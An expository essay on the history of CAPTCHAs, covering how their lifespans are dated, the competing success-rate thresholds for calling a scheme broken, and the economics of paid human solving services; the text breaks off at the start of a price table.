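# How long CAPTCHAs lasted, and what counts as breaking one

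## What a CAPTCHA is and how its lifespan can be dated

A CAPTCHA is an automatic test that a website gives visitors to admit people and stop programs. The most familiar kind shows a distorted word and asks the visitor to type it. Other kinds play a recording of spoken digits, or ask for every photograph in a grid that contains a bus. The name dates from 2000 and stands for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart. It alludes to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a human judge try to tell a machine from a person by asking questions, though in a CAPTCHA the judge is a computer. *CAPTCHA* (Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and colleagues, 2003), the paper that set out the theory, defines a CAPTCHA as a program that can generate and grade tests that most humans can pass and current computer programs cannot. Researchers at Microsoft called the same thing a human interaction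 proof, or HIP.

Because the definition refers to current programs, a test can stop being a CAPTCHA without anyone changing it. Websites have gone through several kinds since 1997 as programs became able to solve them. How long each kind lasted depends a good deal on which events one counts as its beginning and end.

### What the tests protect, and how they work

Most of the abuse that CAPTCHAs are meant to stop consists of using a program to repeat something that anyone may do once. In *Protecting Websites with Reading-Based CAPTCHAs*, Henry Baird and Mark Luk (2003) give the example of eBay sellers who used programs to rate themselves favourably thousands of times. The standard case is free e-mail. Virus Bulletin's *Evading CAPTCHA* (2008) explained that spammers want accounts at large providers such as Yahoo and Google because these companies attach proof to each outgoing message that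 it came from their systems, and spam filters then treat it more leniently. Ticketmaster's ticket search and Register.com's lookup of domain-name owners also used CAPTCHAs, and Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) collected challenges from both for *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*. On blogs, the tests keep out bogus comments, which spammers usually post to raise a website's search ranking, according to Local Power's *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically*. By November 2003, small sites could add a test free of charge with the few lines of code that Chirag Mehta offered for any web form in *Block Spam Bots With Free CAPTCHA Service*.

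An early example of people using programs to manipulate a website came in November 1999, when the news site Slashdot ran an online poll asking readers to name the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program to vote for their university, and students at MIT responded with their own. Von Ahn and colleagues report that MIT won by 124 votes, 21,156 to 21,032, while no school apart from these two reached 1,000.

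To make a text challenge, a program picks a word or random string and a typeface, draws the string as an image and then degrades the image. It grades the typed answer by comparing it with the original string, so it never has to read the image. Von Ahn and colleagues point out that this restricts the choice of test. A CAPTCHA needs a problem that is hard for computers to solve, but for which a computer can produce endless new instances together with their answers. Tests based on judging whether a paragraph makes sense were hard to generate, because programs were about as bad at writing sensible paragraphs as at recognising them.

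### AltaVista, 1997

The first working system came from the search engine AltaVista, which let anyone submit a web address for indexing. Some site owners wrote programs that submitted huge numbers of addresses to distort the rankings. In 1997 Andrei Broder and colleagues at Digital Equipment Corporation, AltaVista's owner, devised a filter that showed an image of random characters in mixed typefaces and accepted the address only if the visitor typed the characters correctly.

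Their patent, *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems*, applied for in April 1998, describes a server that generates a random string, distorts it, lays it over a confusing background such as a maze, and sends the picture to the visitor. The server also sends a hash, a kind of scrambled fingerprint, computed from the correct answer, the time, the visitor's request and a secret that only the server holds. The visitor's browser returns the typed guess along with the time and the hash. The server then computes a new hash from the guess and grants the request if the two hashes match and the time limit has not run out. This way the server doesn't need to keep a record of which challenge it sent to whom. The inventors thought an eight-character string and a five-minute limit were sufficient, and they also described a spoken version with added noise.

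Broder told Baird and Popat that the filter had cut spam submissions by "over 95%" (*Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis*, 2002). It was meant only to defeat the optical character recognition (OCR) software then on sale. In September 2000 Udi Manber, chief scientist of Yahoo, asked the Carnegie Mellon group for a test that would keep advertising programs out of chat rooms. The group's requirements went further than the filter's, and included resistance to automatic attack "for many years", even if the attackers had the test's source code.

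### The argument from hard AI problems

Nobody can prove that a test will meet that standard. Von Ahn and colleagues concede this because the human brain passes the test, and if one regards the brain as a program, then a program that passes already exists. They borrow a substitute for proof from cryptography. Cryptographers cannot prove that factoring large numbers is hard, so they assume it is and show that anyone who breaks the cipher must also have found a fast way to factor. Von Ahn and colleagues argue that, similarly, anyone who writes a program that passes a CAPTCHA should also have solved an open problem in AI.

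Formally, a test is (α, β)-human executable if at least a share α of people each have a probability greater than β of passing it. Only an experiment can establish this. The test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if, in addition, any program that passes it with probability greater than η could be used as part of a program that solves a hard AI problem. A problem is hard if no current program can solve it with a given accuracy within a given time, and people who work in AI agree that such a program would be difficult to find. For example, with α = 0.95, β = 0.9 and η = 0.01, at least 95% of people would each pass more than 90% of the time, and a program that passed more than 1% of the time would be an advance in AI.

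The paper calls this a win-win because either the test holds and websites can tell people from programs, or someone breaks it and in doing so solves a useful problem. The paper also expresses the hope that attackers would end up doing AI research, much as codebreaking had advanced the study of factoring.

They also saw a weakness in the analogy with cryptography. A cryptographer who fears that 1,024-bit numbers have become too easy to factor can move to 2,048 bits, but there is no comparable way to make reading distorted words harder. An operator can instead repeat the test. A program that passes one challenge in ten will pass two in a row only once in a hundred attempts, but a person who passes nine times in ten will pass both only 81% of the time. A more lenient pass mark over many rounds fixes this, though the number of rounds needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between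 human and machine success rates. Repetition therefore helps least when the gap has nearly closed, which is when an operator most needs it. However, a CAPTCHA only has to resist the solvers that exist during the few minutes in which a visitor answers it, while an encrypted message may have to stay secret for decades.

The argument that breaking a CAPTCHA advances science fits the first prominent break fairly well. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik at Berkeley wrote a program that passed Yahoo's distorted-word test with a probability of roughly 0.8. Von Ahn and colleagues welcomed it as progress in reading text, though no proof linked that particular test to the general problem. But the test drew on a list of only about 561 English words, so a program that guessed at random would pass once in 561 tries, and Chellapilla and colleagues considered even that more than enough to break it. The 2003 theory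 excludes such guessing by counting only programs that do better than the best fixed guess. Guessing still matters to an operator with a flood of fake accounts, so a scheme can be broken commercially without any advance in AI.

Later CAPTCHAs moved further from the theory as operators added risk analysis, which scores a visitor by browser, network address and behaviour. According to *Aura-CAPTCHA* (2025), version 3 of Google's reCAPTCHA replaced the visible challenge with a score between 0 and 1. Fooling this kind of scoring does not necessarily require solving an AI problem.

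### The generations

CAPTCHAs fall into five generations, according to the human skill that each draws on.

- Distorted text relies on people's ability to read warped, cluttered or overlapping letters.
- Audio challenges, which sites offer mainly to visitors who cannot see the images, rely on picking out speech from noise.
- Photo classification asks the visitor to sort whole photographs by subject, as in Microsoft's Asirra, which showed cats and dogs.
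- Image grids, as in reCAPTCHA v2 and its competitor hCaptcha, ask for every square or picture that contains a named object.
- Interactive puzzles ask the visitor to drag, rotate, count or find the odd one out, and their designers aim them at multimodal models, AI systems that take in images as well as text.

Other authors classify CAPTCHAs differently. *MCA-Bench* (2025) puts reCAPTCHA v2 among the interactive tests because the visitor clicks. The general direction is undisputed. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey, describes research on hardened CAPTCHAs as moving from transcribing characters to understanding images and then to reasoning, while solvers improved. But the generations overlap heavily, and a new one has seldom replaced the old one immediately.

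### Four dates for one scheme

A scheme here means one operator's particular design. Four dates mark out its life.

| Date | Event | Who usually reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The operator first puts the scheme in front of the public | The operator, or outsiders who notice it |
| First published break | Someone publicly reports a solver whose success rate exceeds a stated threshold | Researchers |
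| First reported abuse in the wild | Someone reports that attackers are getting past the scheme in bulk on a live service | Security firms, journalists or the operator |
| Retirement | The operator withdraws or replaces the scheme | The operator, or outsiders who notice it |

The last three can come in almost any order. Google's audio challenge for reCAPTCHA provides two opposite cases. In 2012 a team prepared a conference talk on Stiltwalker, a program that solved the challenge with 99% accuracy. Hackaday (2012) reported that Google replaced the challenge with a much more complex one about an hour before the talk began, so retirement came slightly before publication. In December 2018 other researchers released code that solved a later version about 90% of the time. In a statement quoted by The Register (2019), they said Google's reCAPTCHA team already knew of the method and had no objection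 to the release "despite its current success rate". That version stayed in service after the break was published, so its lifespan is longer if measured to retirement than to publication.

The date of the published break is the best guide to what programs could do, although authors disagree widely about the threshold for a break. The date of first abuse matters most to an operator. The retirement date reflects a business decision, and an operator may reasonably keep a broken challenge if attackers still have to spend time or money to get past it, or if the risk analysis behind it detects most of the bots.

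### Why the dates are uncertain

Even the date a CAPTCHA was deployed can be hard to establish. Broder's group devised the AltaVista filter in 1997, but in January 2002 he told Baird and Popat only that it had been in use for "over a year", which fits any start from 1997 to the end of 2000. Recent deployments can be hard to date too, despite better archives. Jian Zhen's *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* announced a new check on April 22, 2026, in which the visitor scans a QR code with a phone. PiunikaWeb (2026) then found an October 2025 archived copy of the support page for Google's mobile verification. Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* list the QR challenge as available in preview from July 24, 2026. A historian could defend any of these three dates, which span nine months.

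Revisions are even less well documented. When Chellapilla and colleagues listed successive versions of the commercial text tests, they could label the newer ones only "after May 2004", "late 2004" and "after Aug'04". Some of those changes were substantial. Yahoo had stopped using dictionary words, and Microsoft had added more arcs as clutter. Google Cloud's notes for 2023 to August 2026 list dozens of small updates to its software kits for phones, but no change to the content of the picture puzzles. A solver's success rate from one year may therefore apply to a version that was gone by the next, even though the test kept its name.

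Attackers have good reason to keep a solver private, because it earns money for as long as the operator does not know about it, and the Stiltwalker episode shows how quickly an operator can react to a public one. The first published break is therefore the latest date by which a scheme had become breakable, and the true date may be much earlier. Reports of abuse are of limited help, because a wave of fake accounts looks much the same whether a program or paid workers typed the answers. Operators can see their own traffic, but they tend to publish their successes. *Using Character Recognition and Segmentation to Tell Computer from Humans*, a Microsoft paper, says that the company's test significantly reduced daily registrations at Hotmail. This claim and AltaVista's 95% figure describe the filters while they were working, so they cannot show when the spam came back.

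Academic attention is also uneven. Researchers target the tests on the largest sites, often several at a time. Chellapilla and colleagues reported results for six schemes in a single paper, and *Aura-CAPTCHA* cites an evaluation of fifteen deployed text schemes that found thirteen vulnerable. Schemes that first fall in such a batch all receive the same break date, even if they became weak at different times. An obscure scheme may survive only because no one has tried to break it. Baird and Luk believed that their design, BaffleText, had the strongest defences of any known CAPTCHA, but they asked how anyone could verify this and invited their colleagues to attack it.

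Finally, schemes still in service have no end date. Statisticians call such records right-censored, meaning they give only a minimum lifespan. Zhen describes Fraud Defense as the next evolution of reCAPTCHA, but customers' existing installations continue unchanged, so reCAPTCHA has a successor but has not been retired. The newest puzzles may also lack a break date. In September, Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, relayed an account of a powerful Claude model that went over the same images in an odd-one-out puzzle until the challenge expired. The account covers one model on one occasion and gives no success rate. Leaving these schemes out of a comparison, or treating today's date as their end, would make CAPTCHAs look shorter-lived than they are.

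### The death of a scheme and the death of a generation

A CAPTCHA scheme's lifespan ends when that particular design stops keeping programs out. A generation lasts until no redesign that relies on the same human skill can keep them out at a difficulty people will tolerate. Individual schemes often fail, and this may mean little for their generation. After Google was told that the *unCaptcha* program could solve its spoken digits, it switched to spoken phrases, which the program's second version solved more accurately than the first had solved digits. These two failures did not settle whether another audio scheme could have worked.

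A generation of CAPTCHAs can also be broken in parts, as distorted text was. A solver has to find where each letter is (segmentation) and then identify it (recognition). *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (2005) reported that programs recognized letters at least as well as people under all the distortions in common use, once they knew where the letters were. Chellapilla and colleagues concluded that designers should make segmentation the hard part, and text CAPTCHAs continued on that basis. The researchers also expected that fewer challenges would be easy for people and hard for programs over time, because computers improve and human readers do not.

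Operators don't announce the end of a CAPTCHA generation, so its date is always a judgement. One reasonable sign is the arrival of a generic solver, a program that handles new schemes without being redesigned for each one. Disappearance from the web is a poorer sign, because older tests can remain in use for people who can't take the newer ones. Google's help page for the phone check still offers visual and audio challenges to people who cannot complete it, and blind visitors will need an audio test even if programs can pass it.

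## How high a success rate makes a scheme broken

Researchers have set the success rate that counts as breaking a CAPTCHA anywhere from 0.01% to 50%, so the date of a scheme's first published break depends on which threshold one uses. They disagree mostly about how much a failed attempt costs the attacker, how much a pass is worth, and how many attempts a website will allow.

### One in 10,000

The strictest threshold in common use comes from Microsoft. In 2005 Chellapilla and colleagues wrote that, "depending on the cost of the attack and the value of the service", programs should succeed no more than once in 10,000 attempts, or 0.01%, while people should succeed nearly 90% of the time. They warned that a test that people pass 90% of the time and programs pass 1% of the time may be too weak, because a program can often retry at almost no cost.

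Chellapilla and colleagues based the figure on what it would cost a spammer to hire people to solve CAPTCHAs instead. One answer opens an e-mail account that can send many messages, so they put the cost at no more than about 0.002 cents a message. Their lowest estimate of what spammers charged or earned was around 0.0025 cents a message, and many charged or earned five to ten times that. A spammer who hired people would therefore make a profit of at least 0.0005 cents a message, and of 0.0105 to 0.023 cents at the higher prices.

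On these figures a CAPTCHA cannot make spam unprofitable, since the spammer can always pay people to answer. At best, a designer can ensure that using a program is no cheaper than paying people. A program that passes once in 10,000 attempts must process 10,000 challenges, on average, for each account, and the threshold is about right if that costs as much as one human answer. But Chellapilla and colleagues gave no price for an automated attempt alongside these figures, so the figures support a low threshold but not the choice of 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 1,000.

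Microsoft's researchers worked out the 0.01% figure as a design target for free e-mail, but later writers tended to drop the conditions. *User Perception of CAPTCHAs* (Reddy and Cheng, 2024) cites success rates of 0.01% for programs and 90% for people as the ideal, without mentioning cost. *A Low-Cost Attack against the hCaptcha System* (Hossen and Hei, 2021) goes further and uses the target as a general definition, stating that a scheme is broken if programs solve it more than 0.01% of the time.

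### Looser thresholds

Another Microsoft group soon relaxed the target. According to Hossen and Hei, the designers of Asirra, the cats-and-dogs test, tolerated a success rate of up to 0.6%. In *Asirra* (2007), Elson, Douceur and colleagues expected programs to do far worse, with at best a 1 in 54,000 chance. But they had also estimated what machine vision might achieve, and Golle, in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, gives their estimate as 0.2%. That rate would break the scheme under the 0.01% rule but not under the 0.6% one. Golle's own program solved 10.3% of challenges, enough to break the scheme under either rule.

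Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, called a threshold of 0.01% "too ambitious" because random guesses can succeed that often, and they set theirs at 1%. Baecher, Fischlin and colleagues (2010), in *CAPTCHAs*, attributed to the developers of reCAPTCHA a looser rule of thumb that a scheme is broken if programs solve more than 5% of its challenges.

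Hossen and Hei aimed for a success rate above 50%. They assumed an attacker with one small computer and one network address, who can tolerate few failures. An attacker with thousands of machines can tolerate a much lower success rate, so the threshold is higher for attackers with fewer resources.

The choice of threshold can change whether a scheme counts as broken. The two lowest success rates that Chellapilla and colleagues reported in 2005 were 4.9% against Ticketmaster's test and 4.89% against Google's. Both schemes count as broken under the 0.01% and 1% standards but not under the 5% standard.

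### What the percentages amount to

If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one pass in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The table shows this chance for the rival thresholds and for a solver with a 30% success rate.

| Success rate per attempt | Expected passes in 10,000 attempts | Chance of at least one pass in 100 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of a pass |
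|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 1% | 29,956 |
| 0.6% | 60 | 45% | 498 |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 299 |
| 5% | 500 | 99.4% | 59 |
| 30% | 3,000 | almost 100% | 9 |
| 50% | 5,000 | almost 100% | 5 |

The success rate matters most to a spammer who needs accounts in bulk, because it determines the expected number of passes. Someone who wants to get through once needs only a good chance of at least one pass, so a 5% success rate instead of 50% means a few dozen more attempts.

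The last column also gives the number of consecutive failures a tester needs to conclude, with 95% confidence, that a solver's true success rate is below the figure in the first column. For 0.01% this is about 30,000, because a solver that passed once in 10,000 attempts on average would still have a 5% chance of failing 30,000 times in a row. As a rule of thumb, if a solver fails all *N* attempts, the tester can conclude with the same confidence that its true rate is below about 3/*N*.

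Few researchers test on anything like that scale. Bursztein and colleagues asked for at least 1,000 challenges that the solver had not seen in training. A solver then needs ten correct answers to reach 1%, so one easy challenge cannot decide the result. This sample size is reasonable for their own threshold, though ten passes in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%. It is far too small for the Microsoft threshold, because 1,000 straight failures would show only that the rate was below 0.3%.

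Chellapilla and colleagues estimated overall success rates by multiplying the results of separate segmentation and recognition tests, rather than by counting solved challenges. They tested segmentation on 500 challenges of each kind and recognition on 200. For Google's test, the program separated the letters correctly in 10.2% of challenges and read 89.3% of single letters correctly. With an average of 6.5 letters per challenge, the estimated success rate is 0.102 × 0.893^6.5, or 4.89%. This calculation assumes that errors on different letters are independent.

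Small samples are good enough when the success rate is high. Baecher and colleagues used only 100 challenges for each of two German government tests and solved 70% and 68%, rates too high to be luck. They also describe an attack on an early reCAPTCHA by a researcher named Wilkins, who reported solving 5% of 200 challenges. Ten successes in 200 fit a true rate of roughly 2% to 9%, so this result is too imprecise to show whether that version was broken under the 5% rule. Showing that a scheme is sound takes far more challenges than showing that it is broken, and even 30,000 failures would show only that it resists one solver.

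### Solvers that skip hard challenges

Most websites let visitors ask for a new challenge, so a program can skip those it is unlikely to solve. Bursztein and colleagues therefore distinguish coverage, the share of challenges that a solver attempts, from precision, the share of its attempts that are correct. Multiplying the two gives the share of all challenges solved.

Suppose a program sees 10,000 challenges, of which 1,000 are easy. It can solve 80 of the easy ones and 20 of the rest. If it answers everything, its coverage is 100% and its precision is 1%. If it answers only the easy ones, its coverage falls to 10% and its precision rises to 8%. It gets 80 passes instead of 100 but makes 920 mistakes instead of 9,900, which is a large advantage where a site limits wrong answers from each network address.

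Bursztein and colleagues applied their 1% threshold to precision and set no minimum for coverage. By their definition, a solver that attempts one challenge in 100, and gets one in 100 of those right, breaks a scheme. But it passes only one in 10,000 of the challenges it sees, which the Microsoft rule allows if skipped challenges count as attempts. When authors quote a single success rate without saying whether the solver could skip challenges, readers can't tell whether the rate covers all challenges or only those attempted.

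### Blind guessing

Whether 0.01% is too strict because guesses can succeed depends on how many answers are possible. Chellapilla and colleagues note that eight keystrokes allow more than a trillion answers, so a guess at a random eight-character string has almost no chance. But a guess against Yahoo's early test had a one-in-561 chance, or 0.18%, which is 18 times Microsoft's 0.01% limit but well below the 0.6% and 1% limits.

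Tests that ask visitors to choose pictures do worse against random guessing. Tossing a coin for each of Asirra's twelve photographs succeeds once in 4,096 attempts, or 0.024% of the time, which exceeds the 0.01% limit even without a classifier. The designers' lower figure of 1 in 54,000 presumably includes their additional safeguards. A grid of nine photographs has 512 possible answers, so a random guess succeeds 0.2% of the time.

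Accepting slightly wrong answers further raises the odds of passing by chance. When Hossen and Hei deliberately made small mistakes on hCaptcha, they got through after a single challenge 73.5% of the time with at most one wrong picture added, and 71.5% of the time with one right picture missing. With nine pictures, nine of the 512 possible answers are wrong by a single picture. If about 72% of those pass, a blind guesser would succeed nearly 1.5% of the time, which exceeds even the 1% threshold. A rule that counts a test as broken when blind guessing succeeds is measuring the number of possible answers, which the designer can increase by adding pictures or rounds, though this makes more work for visitors.

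### What has been broken

So far "broken" has meant that a program can answer the challenges. In a 2006 talk, *Bot, Cyborg and Automated Turing Test* (2009), Yan distinguished this from two other kinds of failure.

In Yan's account, breaking the challenges is as hard as solving the underlying AI problem. Breaking the authentication protocol means getting the site to accept a program as a human visitor. A program can do this by solving the challenges or by relaying them to unwitting people on another website, which requires no advance in AI. Defeating the bot defence is broader still, because it can happen even when the visitor who passes the test is human. In an online role-playing game, for example, a program can play for hours, call its owner to answer whenever a challenge appears, and then continue playing.

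Yan expressed the attacker's cost as *C* = *f* × *t* × *c*, where *f* is how often challenges appear, *t* is the period over which they appear and *c* is the average cost of solving one. A CAPTCHA works only while *f* × *c* is prohibitively high. A solver's success rate affects only *c*, which a good solver drives towards zero and cheap labour also lowers. The operator can respond by raising *f*, but game players won't put up with a test every few minutes. In fast shooting games *f* has to be practically zero, so a CAPTCHA offers no protection however hard its challenges are.

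Baecher and colleagues wrote that whether a CAPTCHA is secure "depends heavily on the application", and contrasted advertisements on a blog with a program trying to break into an e-mail account. One of the CAPTCHAs they targeted protected applications for a German government bonus of up to €2,500 for scrapping an old car. The bonus was paid first come, first served, so even one early pass might be worth having. Another protected a bank's login page, where an attacker using a solver with a 1% success rate would have to try about 100 challenges for each password guess. That is a real obstacle, even though the scheme is broken by most definitions. Unlike Yan, they excluded human labour and relaying from their definition of a break.

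### The operators' reply

Operators can object that nobody gets 10,000 attempts. A site can count failures, slow a visitor down or refuse to serve more challenges, and a per-attempt success rate doesn't reflect these limits.

*Counteracting Random Guess Attacks Against Human Interactive Proofs with Token Buckets* (Elson, Howell and Douceur, 2009), a patent application by Asirra's designers, describes one such defence. The server gives each network address and each user session a stock of tokens, for example 100, and every answer uses one up. Once the stock is empty, the server treats a correct answer as wrong but adds a few tokens, so the visitor has to be right a second time before those run out. If the refill allows three attempts, a person who is right 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed again. A program with a 1% success rate has only a 3% chance of a second success, so its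 chance of getting both falls to about 1 in 3,400. The protection is weaker against an attacker with many addresses, who starts with a full stock at each.

A "broken" test can also look useful in an operator's own records. BridgeDB is a service that gives people in censored countries addresses for reaching the Tor anonymity network. *CAPTCHAs on BridgeDB seem to be getting more difficult*, written in January 2020 by phw, one of the service's developers, compares suspected bot traffic before and after a change of CAPTCHA. On January 28 the bots passed on 4,060 of 4,700 attempts, or 86%. Two days later, with the new CAPTCHA, they passed on 510 of 5,060, or 10%. By any threshold of 5% or lower, the new test was broken from the start, yet it had cut the number of passes by 87%. The figures cover only the first days after the change, before the bots' owners had much time to adapt.

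Outside tests of the wider defences of large services have been less reassuring for operators. Hossen and Hei tried 200 hCaptcha challenges from each of three network addresses: a university's, a commercial privacy service's and one belonging to Tor, which sites often distrust. Their solver succeeded more than 90% of the time from all three. In some trials they did not hide that software was controlling the browser, and they saw no clear difference. They concluded that hCaptcha at the time relied solely on which pictures the user chose.

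For reCAPTCHA v2, the success rate per attempt understates how often a program can get through. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) used free models that solved 58% of nine-photograph challenges and 43.5% of those that divide one picture into sixteen squares. The same models passed 92.6% of 500 live sessions, in which reCAPTCHA could present one challenge after another. Part of the difference comes from retries, since five independent attempts at 43.5% would produce at least one success about 94% of the time. Sivakorn and Gottlieb also marked answers more strictly than reCAPTCHA does. They used browser profiles with no history and no Google account, so a trusted account cannot explain the passes.

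Still, risk analysis probably had some effect. The 37 failed sessions typically ran to the researchers' limit of 20 challenges. If each attempt had an independent 43.5% chance of success, 20 failures in a row would happen about once in 90,000 sessions. Sivakorn and Gottlieb conclude that reCAPTCHA kept rating these visitors as suspicious and serving them challenges. Their solver's weakness on divided pictures may have contributed, since sessions made up only of nine-photograph challenges succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% to 88% for sessions in which at least half the challenges were divided pictures.

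A high success rate per challenge can also overstate how well a solver works in practice. The same researchers tested a Claude model on stored nine-photograph challenges, and it got 95.5% right. On the live service, it sometimes chose the right pictures but took so long that the session expired.

The operators are right that passes per address, per day or per dollar would be better measures, but researchers can report only what they can count from outside. *How Secure is Your Website (2023)* still treats the success rate as key evidence of whether a CAPTCHA is broken. Its results also show that one low rate proves little, since several solving services did poorly on a text test that a rival's software solved more than 90% of the time.

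### Parity with people

By another criterion, a test is broken once programs pass it as often as people do. This avoids the question of cost.

If people pass a CAPTCHA with probability *h* and programs pass with probability *p*, then a pass multiplies the odds that the visitor is human by *h*/*p*. Suppose that nine in ten attempts come from programs and that people pass 90% of the time. If programs pass 0.01% of the time, about one in 1,000 admitted visitors is a program. At 1% it is one in eleven, and at 30% it is three in four. At 90% the answers no longer distinguish people from programs, so the test admits the same mixture that arrived and repeating it doesn't help, though it can still slow visitors down or cost them money.

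Matching the human success rate is a far more demanding standard for an attacker than 1% or 5%, and a scheme can be broken by those lower standards long before a program solves it as well as people do. Human success rates also vary. *Learning to Associate Words and Images Using a Large-scale Graph (2017)* describes a solver that passed 154 of 200 image challenges, or 77%, and compares this with average human rates of 61% to 98% on such tests. The program was either better than people or clearly worse, depending on which human figure is used. *Towards Evaluating the Security of Real-World Deployed Image CAPTCHAs* instead compares its attacks on ten image schemes with workers at eight underground solving services, and finds the attacks about as effective and much faster. This is the relevant comparison for an attacker, because hiring those workers is the alternative to buying or writing a program.

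An operator has to think about ordinary visitors, who may do worse than people paid to solve challenges all day. In Reddy and Cheng's survey, only 28% of 253 respondents said they always passed on the first attempt.

Parity with humans also has to cover the whole challenge. *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* reported parity on single letters in 2005, but this did not end text CAPTCHAs, because programs still had to find the letters first.

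## Human solving services and the economic meaning of broken

Since about 2006, businesses that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs have sold the answers in bulk. A scheme could therefore be called broken once a program can produce correct answers more cheaply than paid workers can. This definition is less arbitrary than a fixed success rate because it is based on a market price.

### From the customer's request to the worker's answer

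*Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) traces a typical order. A customer runs GYC Automator, a program that registers Gmail accounts in bulk, and Gmail shows it a distorted word. The program sends the image to DeCaptcher, a website that sells answers at $2 per thousand. DeCaptcher passes the image to PixProfit, a partner site where workers log in. One of them sees the image in a browser, types the letters and earns a tenth of a cent. The answer returns by the same route, and the program enters it into Gmail's form. Customers pay in advance, usually for at least 1,000 answers, and are not charged for wrong ones.

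A photo grid can change as the visitor clicks, so solving services handle it slightly differently. According to *How Secure is Your Website*, the service loads the challenge itself and poses as the visitor. It then gives the customer a token, a string of characters showing the website that the visitor passed.

No test of humanity can stop solving services, because their human workers can pass any challenge that most people can pass, however hard it is for programs. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) points out that current tests don't tie the token to the browser that requested it, so an attacker's program can present a token that a worker got by solving the challenge elsewhere.

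A defence against paid workers therefore has to check something other than whether a person answered. *Typer vs. CAPTCHA* (2019) proposes challenges that draw on private information, which a stranger would not know. *ThermoCAPTCHA* calls for tokens that work only in the setting where the visitor obtained them. A site can also drop the challenge entirely, as reCAPTCHA v3 does by scoring the visitor's browser session instead. In *Broken Gates* (2026), Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues bought from seven solving services. All seven passed reCAPTCHA v2 in every one of 100 trials, but they averaged 23% against v3.

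### The market in 2010

Motoyama and colleagues studied the CAPTCHA-solving trade as customers and as workers. For up to four and a half months from September 2009, they sent each of eight services a challenge every five minutes, drawn from 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA. They didn't know the correct answers, so they treated the services' most common answer as correct. When they checked about 1,000 challenges by hand, that answer was wrong for about 8% of them.

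They also signed up as workers at PixProfit and at Kolotibablo, which supplied a service called Antigate. To avoid solving challenges for spammers, they submitted each one back to the same service as paying customers and let its workers answer.

The eight services charged from $1 to $20 per thousand answers, but higher prices brought little extra accuracy. Antigate, at $1, had a median error rate of 12.4%, compared with 11.3% for ImageToText, at $20. Seven of the services were right roughly 86% to 89% of the time, and the eighth about 80%. Error rates varied more by CAPTCHA scheme than by service, from a median of 5% on PayPal's challenges to 57% on those of the Chinese video site Youku.

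Half the answers arrived within 14 seconds and three quarters within 20, which is fast enough for most websites. To measure capacity, the researchers sent bursts of requests to find the point at which each service began refusing them. Antigate answered 27 to 41 challenges a second without reaching its limit, which implies at least 400 to 500 people working at once. DeCaptcher and CaptchaBot each managed about 15 a second. Motoyama and colleagues put the industry's capacity at around a million answers a day. That estimate looks cautious, since Antigate alone would exceed two million if it kept up its measured rate around the clock.

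To find out where the workers lived, the researchers made challenges that spelled out digits in 21 languages, with Klingon as a control. Workers who did well on ordinary challenges averaged only 39% correct on the English ones and 35% on those in simplified Chinese. Another challenge asked for the current time in the worker's own language. Of the 1,583 usable replies, 78% matched the time zone that covers China, and about 6% matched India's. The operator of one service, called Mr. E in the paper, said his workers came from China, India, Bangladesh and Vietnam.

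Kolotibablo paid workers between $0.50 and a little over $0.75 per thousand answers, and PixProfit paid $1. At 12 seconds an answer, those rates come to 15 to 30 cents an hour. In 2007, advertisements had commonly offered as much as $10 per thousand. Kolotibablo's 100 best-paid workers averaged $106 a month at the start of December 2009 and $47 a month later, after the site cut its bonuses. Mr. E said that half of his revenue was profit.

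The workers also coped with new kinds of test. Microsoft put Asirra, its cats-and-dogs test, on its Club Bing site in December 2009, and five weeks later DeCaptcher was selling answers to it for $4 per thousand. Only 46.5% of requests succeeded, but the workers had had little time to practise.

### How well people do

Both paid workers and ordinary visitors make mistakes. For *How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?*, Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues (2010) collected more than 318,000 answers to challenges from 13 distorted-text schemes and eight audio schemes. The paper describes these as 318,000 CAPTCHAs, but three people answered each challenge, so there were far fewer distinct challenges. About 279,000 answers came from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and the other 39,000 came from a solving service.

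The researchers had no answer key either, so they estimated accuracy from how often people agreed. If all three people gave the same answer, the researchers counted three correct answers. If two agreed, they counted two, and if all three differed, they assumed one was correct. By this generous measure, the Mechanical Turk workers solved 87% of text challenges and 52% of audio ones, and the solving service solved 84% of text challenges. Text scores ranged from 98% for the payment company Authorize.net to 70% for the Russian e-mail provider Mail.ru.

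eBay's own records look much better. In one week of 2009 the company served nearly 14 million challenges and recorded just over 200,000 failures, which gives a success rate of 98.5%. The Mechanical Turk workers scored 93% on eBay's text challenges. Bursztein and colleagues suggest that eBay's visitors did better because they could ask for a new challenge when one looked too hard. The method of counting also helps, because eBay's rate divides failures by all the challenges served, so a challenge that a visitor abandoned doesn't count as a failure.

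Human error limits how severely a site can punish wrong answers. If a site blocked anyone who failed three times in a row, and attempts were independent, then at the Mechanical Turk success rates it would lock out about one person in 450 with text CAPTCHAs and one in nine with audio ones. A site with a hard test therefore has to allow more retries, which programs can also use.

### The break-even success rate

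Let *c* be the cost of one automated attempt, *p* the solver's success rate and *h* the price of one correct answer from a person. A program needs 1/*p* attempts on average for each correct answer, so each correct answer costs *c*/*p*. Software is the cheaper choice when *c*/*p* is less than *h*, and the break threshold is therefore

*p* = *c*/*h*.

The formula gives Microsoft's 0.01% target when *h* is 10,000 times *c*. Cheaper labour raises the threshold. If wages halve, an automated solver needs twice the success rate to compete, so a scheme can count as less broken even though attackers now pay less to get past it.

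The human price has changed surprisingly little since 2010, although the tests have changed a great deal.

| Period | Price per 1,000 answers | Reported by |
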